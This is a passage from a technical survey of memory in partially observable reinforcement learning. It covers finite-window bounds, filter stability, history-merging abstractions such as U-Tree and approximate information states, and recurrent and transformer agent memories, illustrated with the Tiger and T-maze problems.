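which is $0.5 \times 1.4 = 0.7$ in this example. The first part is the effect of random transitions, which make the past matter less. The second allows for observations that move beliefs apart. If $\lambda < 1$ and exploration reaches every hidden state, the extra cost with a window of $m$ past steps is at most

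$$\frac{4C\lambda^m}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The error therefore shrinks exponentially as the window grows, but the bound is large for short windows. In the example, the cost per step is at most 4 and $\gamma = 0.8$, so no policy can have a total discounted cost above 20. The bound is $400 \times 0.7^m$, which is below 20 only for $m \geq 9$, and there are already 524,288 windows at $m = 9$. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.2 requires 22 steps and about 35 trillion windows.

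In practice, windows can work much better than the bound suggests. In two other machine-repair examples, $\lambda$ was above 1, so the bound gave no guarantee, but Kara and Yüksel found that the loss still fell as the window grew. The condition $\lambda < 1$ is far from necessary. A perfect sensor has $\delta_O = 0$, which makes $\lambda$ as large as possible for the given transitions, even though the agent then needs only the latest observation.

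### Informative observations

*Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, by Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, proves filter stability by assuming instead that observations are informative, with no assumption about the transitions. A POMDP is observable with constant $\omega$ if, for any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$, the distributions of observations they produce differ by at least $\omega$ times as much as the beliefs do. For listening in the Tiger problem, $\omega = 0.7$.

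Observability, like the weakly revealing condition, has to hold for mixtures of states, so comparing states in pairs isn't enough. Suppose one state always produces observation A, another always produces B, and a third produces either with equal probability. Any two of these states produce different distributions over observations, but an agent can't distinguish the third state from an even mixture of the first two. Observability also requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states.

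If an agent starts from a uniform belief instead of the correct one, the expected difference between the two beliefs after $t$ steps is at most

$$(1-\omega^4)^t\,|S|.$$

With two states and $\omega = 0.7$, this is below 0.01 after 20 steps. Earlier work under the same assumption had proved only polynomial decay, which would have required windows whose length grows polynomially with the horizon. With exponential decay, a length proportional to $\log(|S|H/\varepsilon)/\omega^4$ is enough for a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal over $H$ steps. A planner that knows the model can find such a policy in time

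$$H\,(|\Omega||A|)^{C\log(|S|H/\varepsilon)/\omega^4}$$

for some constant $C$. This is quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* uses the same result about beliefs to learn when the model is unknown.

In a decodable POMDP, a fixed number of recent observations and actions determines the current hidden state, so a long enough window is an information state and involves no approximation. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2025) cites work by Du and colleagues and by Efroni and colleagues that proves learning guarantees under this assumption.

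Golowich and colleagues also argued that their planner is close to the fastest possible. They showed that no algorithm can plan in observable POMDPs in time

$$(|S||A||\Omega|H)^{o(\log(|S||A||\Omega|H/\varepsilon)/\omega)},$$

which rules out polynomial time even when $\omega$ is constant. But this result assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with $n$ variables can be true. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some constant $c > 0$.

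The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time, according to the blog post Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

times a polynomial in the size of the formula. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) is a second refutation.

Golowich and colleagues' lower bound and their result that planning stays hard when observations distinguish only pairs of states therefore no longer have a valid premise. Their argument no longer rules out a polynomial-time planner for observable POMDPs, but this doesn't show that one exists. The new 3-SAT algorithm is still far from polynomial, so a weaker assumption about 3-SAT might support a similar bound.

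The positive results still hold, because neither the planner nor the proof of filter stability relies on the hypothesis. Planning in general POMDPs also remains PSPACE-hard, even if the plan only has to come within a constant error of the optimal value.

### Guarantees for a limited amount of data

Kara and Yüksel's theorem describes the limit of learning but not how quickly the agent approaches it. Finite-time guarantees must account for a mismatch between the data and the superstate MDP the agent is meant to learn. The next observation depends only on the current window in that MDP but on the full history in the data, so the samples for one window come from many different distributions. The samples also aren't independent, because successive windows overlap.

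Anjarlekar and colleagues show that standard methods still work if filter stability is strong enough. They assume that, after any action and observation, the distance between any two beliefs shrinks at least by a factor of $1-\rho$. Two histories with the same window of $m$ steps then have beliefs within $(1-\rho)^m$ of each other. If no reward is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size, the optimal values of the POMDP and the superstate MDP differ by at most

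$$\frac{2R_{\max}\,q}{1-\gamma} + \frac{2R_{\max}\,\gamma q}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma q)}, \qquad q = (1-\rho)^m.$$

This holds for every history, whereas Kara and Yüksel's bound is an average. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $q = 0.01$, it is about $1.9R_{\max}$.

Their algorithm alternates between estimating the value of each action under the current policy and raising the probabilities of actions that have had high estimates so far. It learns the estimates by temporal-difference learning, which moves each one towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. After $T$ steps, the average loss is at most a term of order $T^{-1/4}\log T$ plus a constant. The constant covers the error from the window and, if the agent uses a linear formula instead of a table, the error of that formula. More data reduces only the first term, and halving that term takes 16 times as many steps, ignoring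 the logarithm.

*Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, by Jordan and Kamgarpour, reduces the data needed by estimating the superstate MDP, whose states are windows of recent history. The agent acts at random in a single run, counts how often each window follows another, and solves the resulting MDP. For a fixed window length, reaching an estimation error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, as in a fully visible MDP. Jordan and Kamgarpour calculate that earlier methods based on temporal-difference learning need on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes about 100 times as much data instead of 10,000 times.

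For every history that ends in window $w$, the probability of the next observation is within $(1-\rho)^{m-1}$ of its probability in the superstate MDP. The same bound holds for any average of these probabilities over such histories, so the agent doesn't need to know how often each history occurred. However, the estimation error is not guaranteed to fall below $2(1-\rho)^{m-1}$. Guaranteeing a smaller error requires a longer window, and the amount of data needed grows exponentially with $m$. If the window is allowed to grow, the data requirement scales as $1/\varepsilon^{2+\eta}$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\eta$ is large if beliefs converge slowly.

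The proof assumes that every transition has probability at least $\alpha$ and every observation has probability at least $\beta$. Jordan and Kamgarpour infer that beliefs get closer after every observation, with $\rho = |S|\alpha\beta$. But this fails in their test problem, Probe, where the agent can probe a hidden state that switches with probability 0.05 at each step. If two agents have beliefs of 0.001 and 0.056 in the first state and a probe then points to that state, their beliefs become 0.68 and 0.81, which more than doubles the difference. When every transition has positive probability, the influence of the starting belief still fades exponentially over many steps, so a similar guarantee probably holds with different constants. Anjarlekar and colleagues assume the same one-step property, so their result is narrower than it may appear.

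Even as stated, the guarantee is far too weak to explain the results on Probe. The formulas give $\rho = 0.0025$ and $\eta \approx 3{,}800$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the window would need about 2,400 steps to guarantee an approximation error below 1, where values range from −10 to 10. Jordan and Kamgarpour used windows of one to five observations in the experiment. With enough data, the learned policy's value approached that of the best policy in each superstate MDP, and this value rose with window length.

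### When the clue is older than the window

Forgetting never happens in the T-maze. The goal's side never changes and nothing in the corridor reveals it, so the difference between two agents' beliefs about the side stays the same until they turn at the junction. Neither route to filter stability applies, because the corridor's observability constant is $\omega = 0$ and the transitions from the two versions of the maze don't overlap, which makes $\delta_T = 0$. Jordan and Kamgarpour remark that guarantees for windows seem hopeless without forgetting, because important information could lie arbitrarily far in the past.

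In the Tiger problem, each extra step in the window improves the policy, though by a little less than the one before. In a T-maze with a corridor of length $k$, an agent that walks straight makes $k+1$ observations, from the sign to the junction. If its window holds fewer, it can only guess which way to turn. When the corridor has length 70, lengthening the window from 2 to 70 observations therefore gains nothing, but a window of 71 lets the agent choose correctly every time. A designer who tried windows of 5, 10 and 20 and saw no improvement might wrongly conclude that memory was useless.

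Convergence doesn't reveal the problem either. If episodes restart and the agent explores at random, Q-learning converges to a value of 1.95 for both turning north and turning south. These are the correct averages for a junction window that doesn't contain the sign, and more training only makes the estimates more precise.

A window long enough for the worst case is less likely than a shorter one to match anything the agent saw in training, as the warm–cold game showed.

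An agent with a short window can sometimes preserve an old clue by repeating it in its actions. Suppose walking into a corridor wall leaves the agent where it is. After a north sign, it could bump into the north wall on every second step, and after a south sign, into the south wall. Its window would then always contain a recent bump on the correct side, and at the junction it could turn the same way. This doubles the length of the walk but requires a window of only three observations and the actions between them.

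Q-learning with random exploration wouldn't find this trick. When the agent chooses its actions at random, a bump into the north wall is equally likely after either sign, so bumps carry no information about the sign and the values in the table reflect that. Bumps become informative only once the agent follows the trick, which changes the behaviour policy and therefore the values Q-learning converges to.

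## Merging histories that predict the same future

A window can merge histories that require different actions, and it separates histories that differ only in irrelevant recent details. An agent can instead merge histories that predict the same future. In a T-maze, it could then remember the sign for any number of steps.

### Three criteria

Mustakim and Lehnert describe a framework by Kirtland and colleagues (2026), *Memory as state abstraction over history*, which treats an agent's memory as an abstraction of the history MDP. It classifies memories by whether they preserve the model, the optimal action values or the optimal policy. Ivanov, a co-author, defines the three types in an earlier report. In their exact form, they allow an agent to merge histories $h$ and $g$ under these conditions, from strictest to loosest:

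- **Same rewards and transitions.** For every action, $h$ and $g$ have the same expected reward and the same probabilities for the next abstract state.
- **Same optimal action values.** $Q^*(h,a) = Q^*(g,a)$ for every action $a$.
- **Same optimal action.** Some action is optimal after both.

Each condition implies the next. Histories with the same rewards and transitions have the same optimal values, by the same induction as for equal beliefs, and histories with the same optimal values have the same best action.

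An action can have the same value after two histories that predict different rewards. Suppose that after one history the action earns 9 immediately and nothing later, while after the other it earns 0, then 10 on the next step, and nothing later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the action is worth 9 in both cases.

The criteria lead to very different abstractions of a T-maze with a corridor of length 70 and discounted rewards:

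| Criterion | What the abstract state contains | Abstract states |
|---|---|---|
| Same rewards and transitions | The sign and the agent's position | 142 |
| Same optimal action values | The position, and the sign only at the junction | 72 |
| Same optimal action | "Go east", "turn north" or "turn south" | 3 |

In the corridor, every action has the same value whichever sign the agent saw, so the second criterion merges the two cases. The first criterion keeps them separate because the signs require different turns, and so need different abstract states at the junction. The abstract state one square earlier must be enough to predict which of these comes next, so that square needs two states as well, and the same argument applies to each earlier square back to the start.

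An agent that remembers only "go east" can't work out which way to turn when it reaches the junction. The two looser criteria reduce the number of table entries, but the agent still needs the full history, or some other record of the sign, to find the right entry. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis by Sultan Majeed, avoids the problem by defining abstractions as functions of the full history.

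The strictest criterion doesn't always give the smallest memory either. In Ivanov's example, an agent sees five observations, each 0 or 1, and must then say whether at least three were 1. A counter with four values (0, 1, 2, and 3 or more) is enough. Merging histories with the same future gives 14 classes over the five observations, because histories with different amounts of time left have different futures. It also merges "0, 0, 0, 0" with "0, 0, 0, 1", since neither can reach three 1s, but the counter separates them. Ivanov concludes that merging these classes further can't give a memory as small as the counter.

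Two histories have the same future if, for every sequence of actions, they give the same probability to every sequence of observations, including rewards. Ivanov's definition compares only the last observation in each sequence, which is too weak. For example, two coin tosses that always match have the same individual probabilities as two independent tosses, but the first toss predicts the second only in the matching pair.

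### Learning with merged action values

Q-learning on windows can converge to different values depending on how the agent explores. This can't happen if the merged histories have the same optimal action values. For each history,

$$Q^*(h,a) = \tilde R(h,a) + \gamma \sum_o \tilde T(h,a,hao)\,V^*(hao).$$

Merged histories may differ in the rewards and transitions on the right, but not in their total, so averaging over these histories still gives $Q^*$, as it does for an information state. Majeed proves that Q-learning converges for this class of abstractions, which is much larger than the class that preserves the model.

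The number of abstract states also has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the number of histories. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, every action value is between 0 and 20. With three actions, dividing each range into intervals of width 1 gives at most $20^3 = 8{,}000$ abstract states, and histories in the same state differ by at most 1 in the value of each action. Majeed notes that no such bound exists for abstractions that preserve rewards and transitions. However, the agent would need to know $Q^*$ to assign histories to these states, and it is still trying to learn $Q^*$.

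An agent can merge more histories if it also relabels actions. In the Tiger problem, opening the right door after a growl on the left is the mirror image of opening the left door after a growl on the right. Majeed's thesis covers abstractions that map history-action pairs to pairs of abstract states and abstract actions. In Tiger, the abstract actions could be "listen", "open the door with fewer growls" and "open the other door". This relabelling would reduce the 21 beliefs reachable in ten steps to 11.

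### Why the optimal action is not enough

An abstraction that preserves only the optimal action can represent an optimal policy, but Majeed points out that it doesn't contain enough information for learning, even in simple MDPs.

An agent starts in room A or room B, with equal probability, and sees which room it is in. It can stop, which gives a reward of 3, or enter a vault. The vault contains a box, which is empty if the agent came from A and holds a reward of 10 if it came from B. The agent should open the box in both cases, because any other action gives a reward of −1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, entering the vault has a value of 0 from A and 9 from B, so the agent should stop in A and enter the vault from B.

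Suppose we merge the two histories in which the agent is in the vault. They have the same optimal action, so the agent still learns the right action there. But if it explores at random, Q-learning averages the rewards from the two histories and values opening the box at 5. Entering the vault then seems to be worth 4.5 from either room, so the agent enters from room A and gets nothing, when it could have had 3.

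Requiring merged histories to have the same optimal value as well as the same optimal actions would rule out this merge. Majeed conjectured that this requirement is enough for an optimal policy and found no counterexample in simulations.

Merging histories by their optimal action also makes the abstraction specific to one set of rewards. In the Tiger problem, the agent should open the right door whether it has heard two or three more growls from the left than from the right, so it can merge these histories. If the penalty for meeting the tiger rises from 100 to 1,000, opening the door is worth −20.5 at a lead of two and +4.5 at a lead of three, so the agent has to separate them. An agent that merges histories with equal beliefs can keep its abstraction and only needs to recalculate the values.

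The loosest criterion suits imitation learning better, because an expert supplies the correct actions and the agent needn't learn values. *Divide-and-Remember* (2026), on robot control, requires only that the memory and the current observation predict the expert's action as well as the full history does. However, its measure of how well a memory replaces a history also includes a term for differences in what happens next. In the T-maze, that term would penalise a memory that drops the sign in the corridor.

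### What approximate merging can cost

Exact equality is rare in practice, so an agent usually merges histories that are only similar. Sinha and Mahajan call a summary $z$ an approximate information state if it comes with a reward function $\hat r$ and transition function $\hat P$ that satisfy, for every history and action,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[r \mid h,a] - \hat r(z,a)\big| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \sum_{z'}\big|\Pr(z' \mid h,a) - \hat P(z' \mid z,a)\big| \le \delta.$$

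The agent solves the MDP defined by $\hat r$ and $\hat P$, which gives a value function $\hat V$ and a policy. Compared with the best policy that uses the full history, it loses at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\big(\varepsilon + \gamma\,\delta\,\rho\big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\max \hat V - \min \hat V}{2}.$$

At each step, the reward estimate is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. An error of $\delta$ in the transition probabilities moves at most $\delta/2$ of the probability from one set of next states to another. At worst, this probability moves from the state with the highest value to the state with the lowest, which changes the expected value by $\delta\rho$. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ in the formula adds up these errors over all future steps. The factor of 2 is needed because the agent may undervalue the optimal policy and overvalue its own.

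Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, so that values are between 0 and 20 and $\rho$ is at most 10. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is

$$\frac{2}{0.05}\,(0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.01 \times 10) = 40 \times 0.195 = 7.8.$$

The agent could therefore lose 39% of the largest possible value, even though its transition probabilities are almost exact. A reward error of 0.0025 and a transition error of 0.00026, for example, would guarantee a loss of at most 0.2. With perfect reward estimates, the bound exceeds 20 once $\delta$ is above 0.053, a threshold that corresponds to misplacing less than 3% of the probability.

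The reward part of the bound can't be improved in general. Suppose two actions have true rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, but the summary estimates both at 0.5. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of the worse action loses 0.2 at every step, for a total of 4, which is exactly what the formula gives for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. But the bound can be too pessimistic, because it depends on the size of the errors and not on whether they change any decisions. If every reward estimate is 0.1 too high, the ranking of the actions doesn't change and the agent loses nothing, while the bound is still 4.

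Two refinements can make the bound smaller. One is to use the actual spread of $\hat V$. If the values lie between 8 and 12, $\rho = 2$ and the bound falls from 7.8 to 4.8. The other is to weight errors by how often they occur, as Mustakim and Lehnert do. Their bound is also 7.8 if the errors are the same everywhere, but it is 0.78 if errors occur in only 10% of the discounted time under both the optimal and the learned policy.

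Mustakim and Lehnert show how much merging this second refinement allows. An agent walks along a chain to a goal, and the abstraction merges all the histories before the goal into one state. The last step always reaches the goal and earlier steps never do, so any single transition probability for the merged state is off by at least 1 for some history, using the same measure as $\delta$. But for an agent that starts 20 steps away and walks straight to the goal, the weighted error is only about 0.07 with $\gamma = 0.95$.

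The choice of distance also matters if the summary is a vector of real numbers. If the prediction is 0.500 and the next value is 0.501, the sum above gives the maximum error of 2. Sinha and Mahajan's theorem also allows the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move and gives an error of only 0.001. With this distance, $\rho$ is the largest rate at which $\hat V$ changes with the summary.

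The two errors also give an agent something to minimise, and some neural networks add them to their training objective.

### Adding memory only where it changes the return

McCallum (1995), in *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State*, lets the length of the remembered history vary. The agent stores its experience in a suffix tree, which classifies each history by its most recent step, then the step before that, and so on. The leaves of the tree are the abstract states. Learning works as follows:

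1. The agent records each action, observation and reward, and files this experience under the leaf that matches its recent history.
2. Below each leaf, the tree continues for a few more levels, called the fringe. The agent sorts experiences into the fringe but doesn't yet use it to choose actions.
3. It estimates the rewards and transitions between leaves from the stored experience and updates the action values.
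4. From time to time, it compares the returns in the fringe with those in the leaf above. The return of an experience is its reward plus the discounted value of the leaf that followed.
5. If the returns differ significantly, the fringe nodes become new leaves.

For step 4, McCallum uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In the Tiger problem, one leaf holds the histories that end with listening and hearing a growl on the left. Suppose the agent had opened a door, then listened twice, with the second growl on the left. If it now opens the right door, it gets the prize 97% of the time when the first growl was also on the left, and 50% of the time when the first was on the right. The test can detect this gap of 0.47 at the usual 5% level with about 17 tries of each kind. Detecting the gap of 0.12 between probabilities of 0.97 and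 0.85 takes about 260 of each.

In the Tiger problem, events before the agent opens a door have no effect on the return afterwards, so the tree doesn't branch on them. A tree of depth ten therefore needs at most 5,116 leaves, compared with 60 million possible windows of ten steps.

*Learning to Use Selective Attention and Short-Term Memory in Sequential Tasks* (McCallum, 1996) extended the method to U-Tree, which can split on one feature of an observation at a time, so it can use the growls and ignore a flickering lamp. McCallum tested it on a simulated highway, where the agent steered around slower and faster traffic. The problem had over 21,000 world states and over 2,500 possible observations. U-Tree remembered up to three steps where necessary and needed 143 abstract states, whereas a fixed window of three observations would have produced about 16 billion.

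A suffix tree can merge histories only if they have the same recent steps. In the Tiger problem, it can't merge the 252 sequences with five growls on each side, even though they all lead to a belief of 0.5. It also can't keep an old event without keeping everything that came after it. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) describes what must be remembered more flexibly, as a set of past time steps that predicts the next observation and reward as well as the full history does. At a T-maze junction, the first step, where the sign appears, and the last step are enough, but a suffix that includes the sign must also include the whole corridor.

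As with windows, a longer suffix makes no difference in the T-maze until it includes the sign, so the test detects no difference and the tree doesn't grow unless the fringe is deep enough to reach the sign.

### Scoring whole abstractions

A suffix tree grows one test at a time, whereas Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, scores each candidate map from histories to states and searches for the map with the lowest score. The score is the number of bits needed to write down the sequences of abstract states and rewards, given the agent's actions. It rises when a map has too few states, because the rewards become hard to predict, and when a map has too many, because the states themselves become hard to predict.

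Suppose the agent takes an action in a certain state $n$ times, and $m$ different states follow. Let $H$ be the entropy of their observed frequencies, in bits. Writing down which state followed each time takes about

$$nH + \frac{m-1}{2}\log_2 n$$

bits. The first part is for the outcomes and the second is for their frequencies. The same formula applies to rewards.

For example, suppose an agent has only one action, the reward alternates between 0 and 1, and a lamp is on or off at random. These are the scores of three maps after 1,000 steps:

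| What the state contains | Bits for states | Bits for rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,005 | 1,005 |
| The last reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The last reward and the lamp | 1,016 | 0 | 1,016 |

The agent chooses the map with the lowest total, estimates an MDP over the map's states and solves it. The agent can repeat the search as it collects more data.

But a low score doesn't guarantee a good policy. Suppose an agent in the Tiger problem gathers data by repeatedly listening twice and then opening the right door. If the map ignores growls, each round takes 1 bit, to record whether the agent found the tiger or the prize. If the map keeps track of growls, each round takes 2.2 bits on average, 0.4 for the reward and 1.8 for the growls. The map without growls therefore gets the lower score, even though the agent needs the growls to act well.

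*Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) gives the two parts of the score adjustable weights, which can correct this. Its method searches over suffix trees by making random changes and usually keeping those that improve the score. In the paper's tests, the method outperformed U-Tree. It was competitive with a method that averages over all suffix trees up to a chosen depth, and needed less time and memory.

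### Replacing hidden states with predictions

Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, represent a history only by predictions about what follows it. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. The agent stores predictions for a small set of core tests, chosen so that their predictions determine those for all other tests. In the linear version, every other prediction is a weighted sum of the core predictions. Majeed treats this as another abstraction, which merges histories that have the same predictions for the core tests.

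In the Tiger problem, let $p$ be the probability that the next listen produces a growl on the left. The agent can update $p$ without referring to the tiger. Wherever the tiger is, the probability of hearing left and then right is $0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.1275$. The probability of hearing left twice is therefore $p - 0.1275$, and after a growl on the left, the new prediction is

$$p' = \frac{p - 0.1275}{p}.$$

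Starting from 0.5, this gives 0.745 after one growl on the left and 0.83 after two, the same as a calculation with beliefs. The expected reward for opening the right door is also linear in $p$, about $157p - 124$.

An agent can estimate all these numbers by counting what it observes, which doesn't include the hidden states. Littman and colleagues prove that a POMDP with $|S|$ hidden states needs at most $|S|$ core tests in the linear version. The Tiger problem needs two, which here are a left growl and a right growl. Their probabilities add up to 1.

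However, the predictions are real numbers, as beliefs are, so they don't give a finite table of states. Small errors in them can also have large effects. An error of 0.01 in $p$ changes the expected reward for opening the right door by 1.6. If hearing were only 55% accurate, the same error would change it by 11, because the agent would have to infer everything from predictions that range only from 0.45 to 0.55.

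### Folding the search tree into a graph

A planner with a simulator can merge histories while it searches. POMCP builds a tree with a separate node for every history, so it repeats work whenever different histories lead to similar beliefs. Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search (POMCGS; You et al.) connects such histories to the same node, even if they have different lengths.

Each node stores a belief as a collection of particles. The search starts with one node for the starting belief, then repeats these steps:

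1. It simulates a run from the starting node and chooses actions with the same kind of exploration bonus as POMCP.
2. When it tries an action at a node for the first time, it simulates that action from thousands of the node's particles and groups the results by observation. Each group represents a possible next belief.
3. For each of these beliefs, it looks for an existing node within a distance $\xi$, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If it finds one, it links to that node. Otherwise, it creates a new one.
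4. It updates the action values along the path.

The result is a finite graph that encodes a policy, like the one Kaelbling and colleagues built for the Tiger problem. The agent can follow it without further planning or belief updates, which is useful for devices with little computing power or energy. People can also inspect the policy before using it.

In the Tiger problem with $\xi = 0.1$, the graph needs only five nodes, for beliefs of 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. A third growl in a row from the left raises the belief from 0.97 to 0.995, which is close enough to share the 0.97 node.

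With $\xi = 0.3$, the planner merges too much. The beliefs 0.85 and 0.97 are only 0.24 apart, so a second growl on the left leads back to the node for 0.85. The planner calculates rewards from the belief stored in the node, so it always values opening the right door at −6.5, and the agent listens forever.

You et al. justify merging by noting that the optimal value is a continuous function of the belief. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, the optimal values of two beliefs 0.3 apart differ by at most 3. This limits the error from a single merge, but a run through the graph can pass through many merges.

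They tested POMCGS on seven problems, using $\xi = 0.1$ for the smaller ones and 0.3 for the larger ones. In Light Dark, an agent can measure its position accurately only in a lit area. In the two Roomba problems, a cleaning robot has to work out where it is, using either a collision sensor or a distance sensor. In Laser Tag, a robot chases a target with eight noisy distance readings. The table gives average discounted returns:

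| Problem | POMCGS | Best other offline planner | Best online planner, 3 seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocksample (7, 8) | 21.13 | 21.45 | 21.08 |
| Rocksample (11, 11) | 19.24 | 21.56 | 20.55 |
| Rocksample (15, 15) | 16.28 | 13.70 | 18.32 |
| Light Dark | 3.74 | 2.94 | 3.76 |
| Roomba, collision sensor | 0.31 | could not run | −0.41 |
| Roomba, distance sensor | 0.79 | could not run | 0.73 |
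| Laser Tag | −19.42 | could not run | −8.82 |

POMCGS planned offline for one to six hours, depending on the problem. It came close to or beat the best online planner on every problem except Laser Tag, and it could handle problems on which the other offline planners failed. Its standard errors on RockSample were 1.1 to 1.4, so small differences there mean little.

In Laser Tag, a robot trying to catch a target can receive about 1.5 million different observations. An offline planner has to prepare for all of them, so POMCGS sorts them into clusters. After three hours of planning, it hadn't found a complete policy. You et al. suggest that the clusters may have been poor, or that merging may have removed distinctions the robot needed as it gradually narrowed down the target's position.

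Choosing $\xi$ involves a compromise between speed and quality. On the smallest rocksample problem, raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced the iterations needed but also lowered the value of the policy. POMCGS stops when its estimated upper and lower bounds on the value of its own graph are close. These bounds don't show how far the graph is from the optimal policy, and You and colleagues leave a proof of convergence as an open question.

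## Training a memory, and checking that it keeps enough

Most deep reinforcement learning agents learn how to update their agent state, a vector of numbers, while they learn how to act. This requires neither a model of the world nor a list of candidate abstractions. But it doesn't guarantee that the vector contains what the agent needs, so a designer has to check.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network calculates each agent state from the previous one and the latest input $x_t$, which consists of the new observation and often the last action and reward. A common type, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), does this in two steps:

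$$\tilde z_t = \tanh\big(Wx_t + U(r_t \odot z_{t-1}) + b\big), \qquad z_t = (1-g_t)\odot z_{t-1} + g_t \odot \tilde z_t.$$

The first equation computes candidate values, and the second mixes them with the old ones. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Training adjusts the weights $W$, $U$ and $b$. The gates $r_t$ and $g_t$ contain numbers between 0 and 1, which the network calculates from $x_t$ and $z_{t-1}$. Where an entry of $g_t$ is 0, the old value does not change.

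In a T-maze with a corridor of length 70, the network has to store the sign and then keep this gate almost closed. If the gate is at 0.01 on every step, about half of the stored value is left after 70 steps. At 0.1, only 0.06% is left.

Recurrent networks learn by backpropagation through time, which replays a recorded run and calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected the loss, including through its effects on all later agent states. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* that this loss usually comes from the rewards, so training pushes the vector to contain what the policy needs rather than everything about the hidden state.

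However, the effect of an early update on a late reward passes through every update in between and can fade just as the stored value does. Learners also often cut long runs into segments to save computation. If each segment has 20 steps, a wrong turn at the junction can't change how the network stores the sign it saw 70 steps earlier.

Despite these problems, ordinary recurrent agents are a strong baseline for many POMDPs if carefully tuned, as Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov found in 2022 (cited in Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026, *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*).

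The recurrent part may not need training. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, gave a GRU random weights, froze them, and trained only the layers that read the vector. In one of their agents, this reduced the number of trainable parameters from 1.12 million to 332,000. The frozen networks retained inputs over hundreds of steps and matched trained ones on most tasks, with modest losses on a few. A random network mixes its inputs arbitrarily, but good enough trained layers can often separate them again. However, Wang, He and Jin cite an earlier study in which agents with frozen networks failed on several counting tasks.

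In *The Act of Remembering*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) had the agent choose at each step both what to do and whether to push its current observation into a small buffer. In a T-maze, a buffer with one slot is enough if the agent stores the sign and nothing afterwards. They also tested a memory of $k$ bits that the agent could set freely, but this multiplies the number of actions by $2^k$ and lets the agent record things that never happened. In one task, the agent has to press a button to turn off a force that pulls it down. It could reach an agent state with a high estimated value by setting the bit for "force off" without pressing the button. The buffer prevents this because it holds only real observations. Agents with the buffer usually needed less experience than agents with an LSTM, the older gated network that Bakker used for the T-maze, and were faster to train.

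### Transformers

A transformer keeps a stored record of each past step and looks up the relevant ones when it needs them. For each step $i$, it stores two vectors, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. At the current step, it calculates a query $q$ and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$\sum_{i \le t} w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)},$$

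where $d$ is the length of the keys. At the T-maze junction, the query should match the key of the sign, so that nearly all the weight goes to that step. The sign then affects the decision directly instead of through 70 updates, and training can strengthen this link directly too.

A transformer's drawback is that its stored record grows with each step. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, used a small transformer with three layers and vectors of 256 numbers, which stores about 6 kB per step. That is 3 MB after 500 steps and about 5 GB after a day of controlling a robot at ten steps per second. A GRU state of 256 numbers takes 1 kB however long the agent runs. Computation also grows, because at each step the transformer attends to all the earlier ones. A run eight times as long takes about 64 times as much attention computation in total. *Why Linear Recurrent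 Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this quadratic growth as one reason transformers have had less impact in reinforcement learning than elsewhere.

Transformer-XL limits memory and computation by storing vectors for only a fixed number of past steps. This makes it a kind of window again, although each stored vector can contain some information from before the window.

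Remembering an event is also different from learning which past action deserves credit for a reward. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023) separated the two with a pair of T-mazes. In the passive version, the agent sees the sign without doing anything, while in the active version it must first go and look for the sign, and the reward for doing so comes only much later. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) summarises their finding as showing that transformers are good at remembering but don't assign credit correctly to past actions.

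### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

*CORA* (Penzkofer, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of memory on MemoryS11, a small grid world similar to the active T-maze. The agent has to look at an object, walk down a corridor and choose the matching object at the end. One kind of memory is Mamba2, a modern recurrent network. Another is CORA's own memory, whose fixed update shrinks the old vector slightly, rotates it to mark the passing of time, and adds the new input.

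| Memory | Parameters | Steps per second | Steps of experience to reach the best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 2.63 million | 455 | about 2.5 million |
| Mamba2 | 2.36 million | 551 | more than 5 million |
| CORA | 0.30 million | 597 | about 2.5 million |

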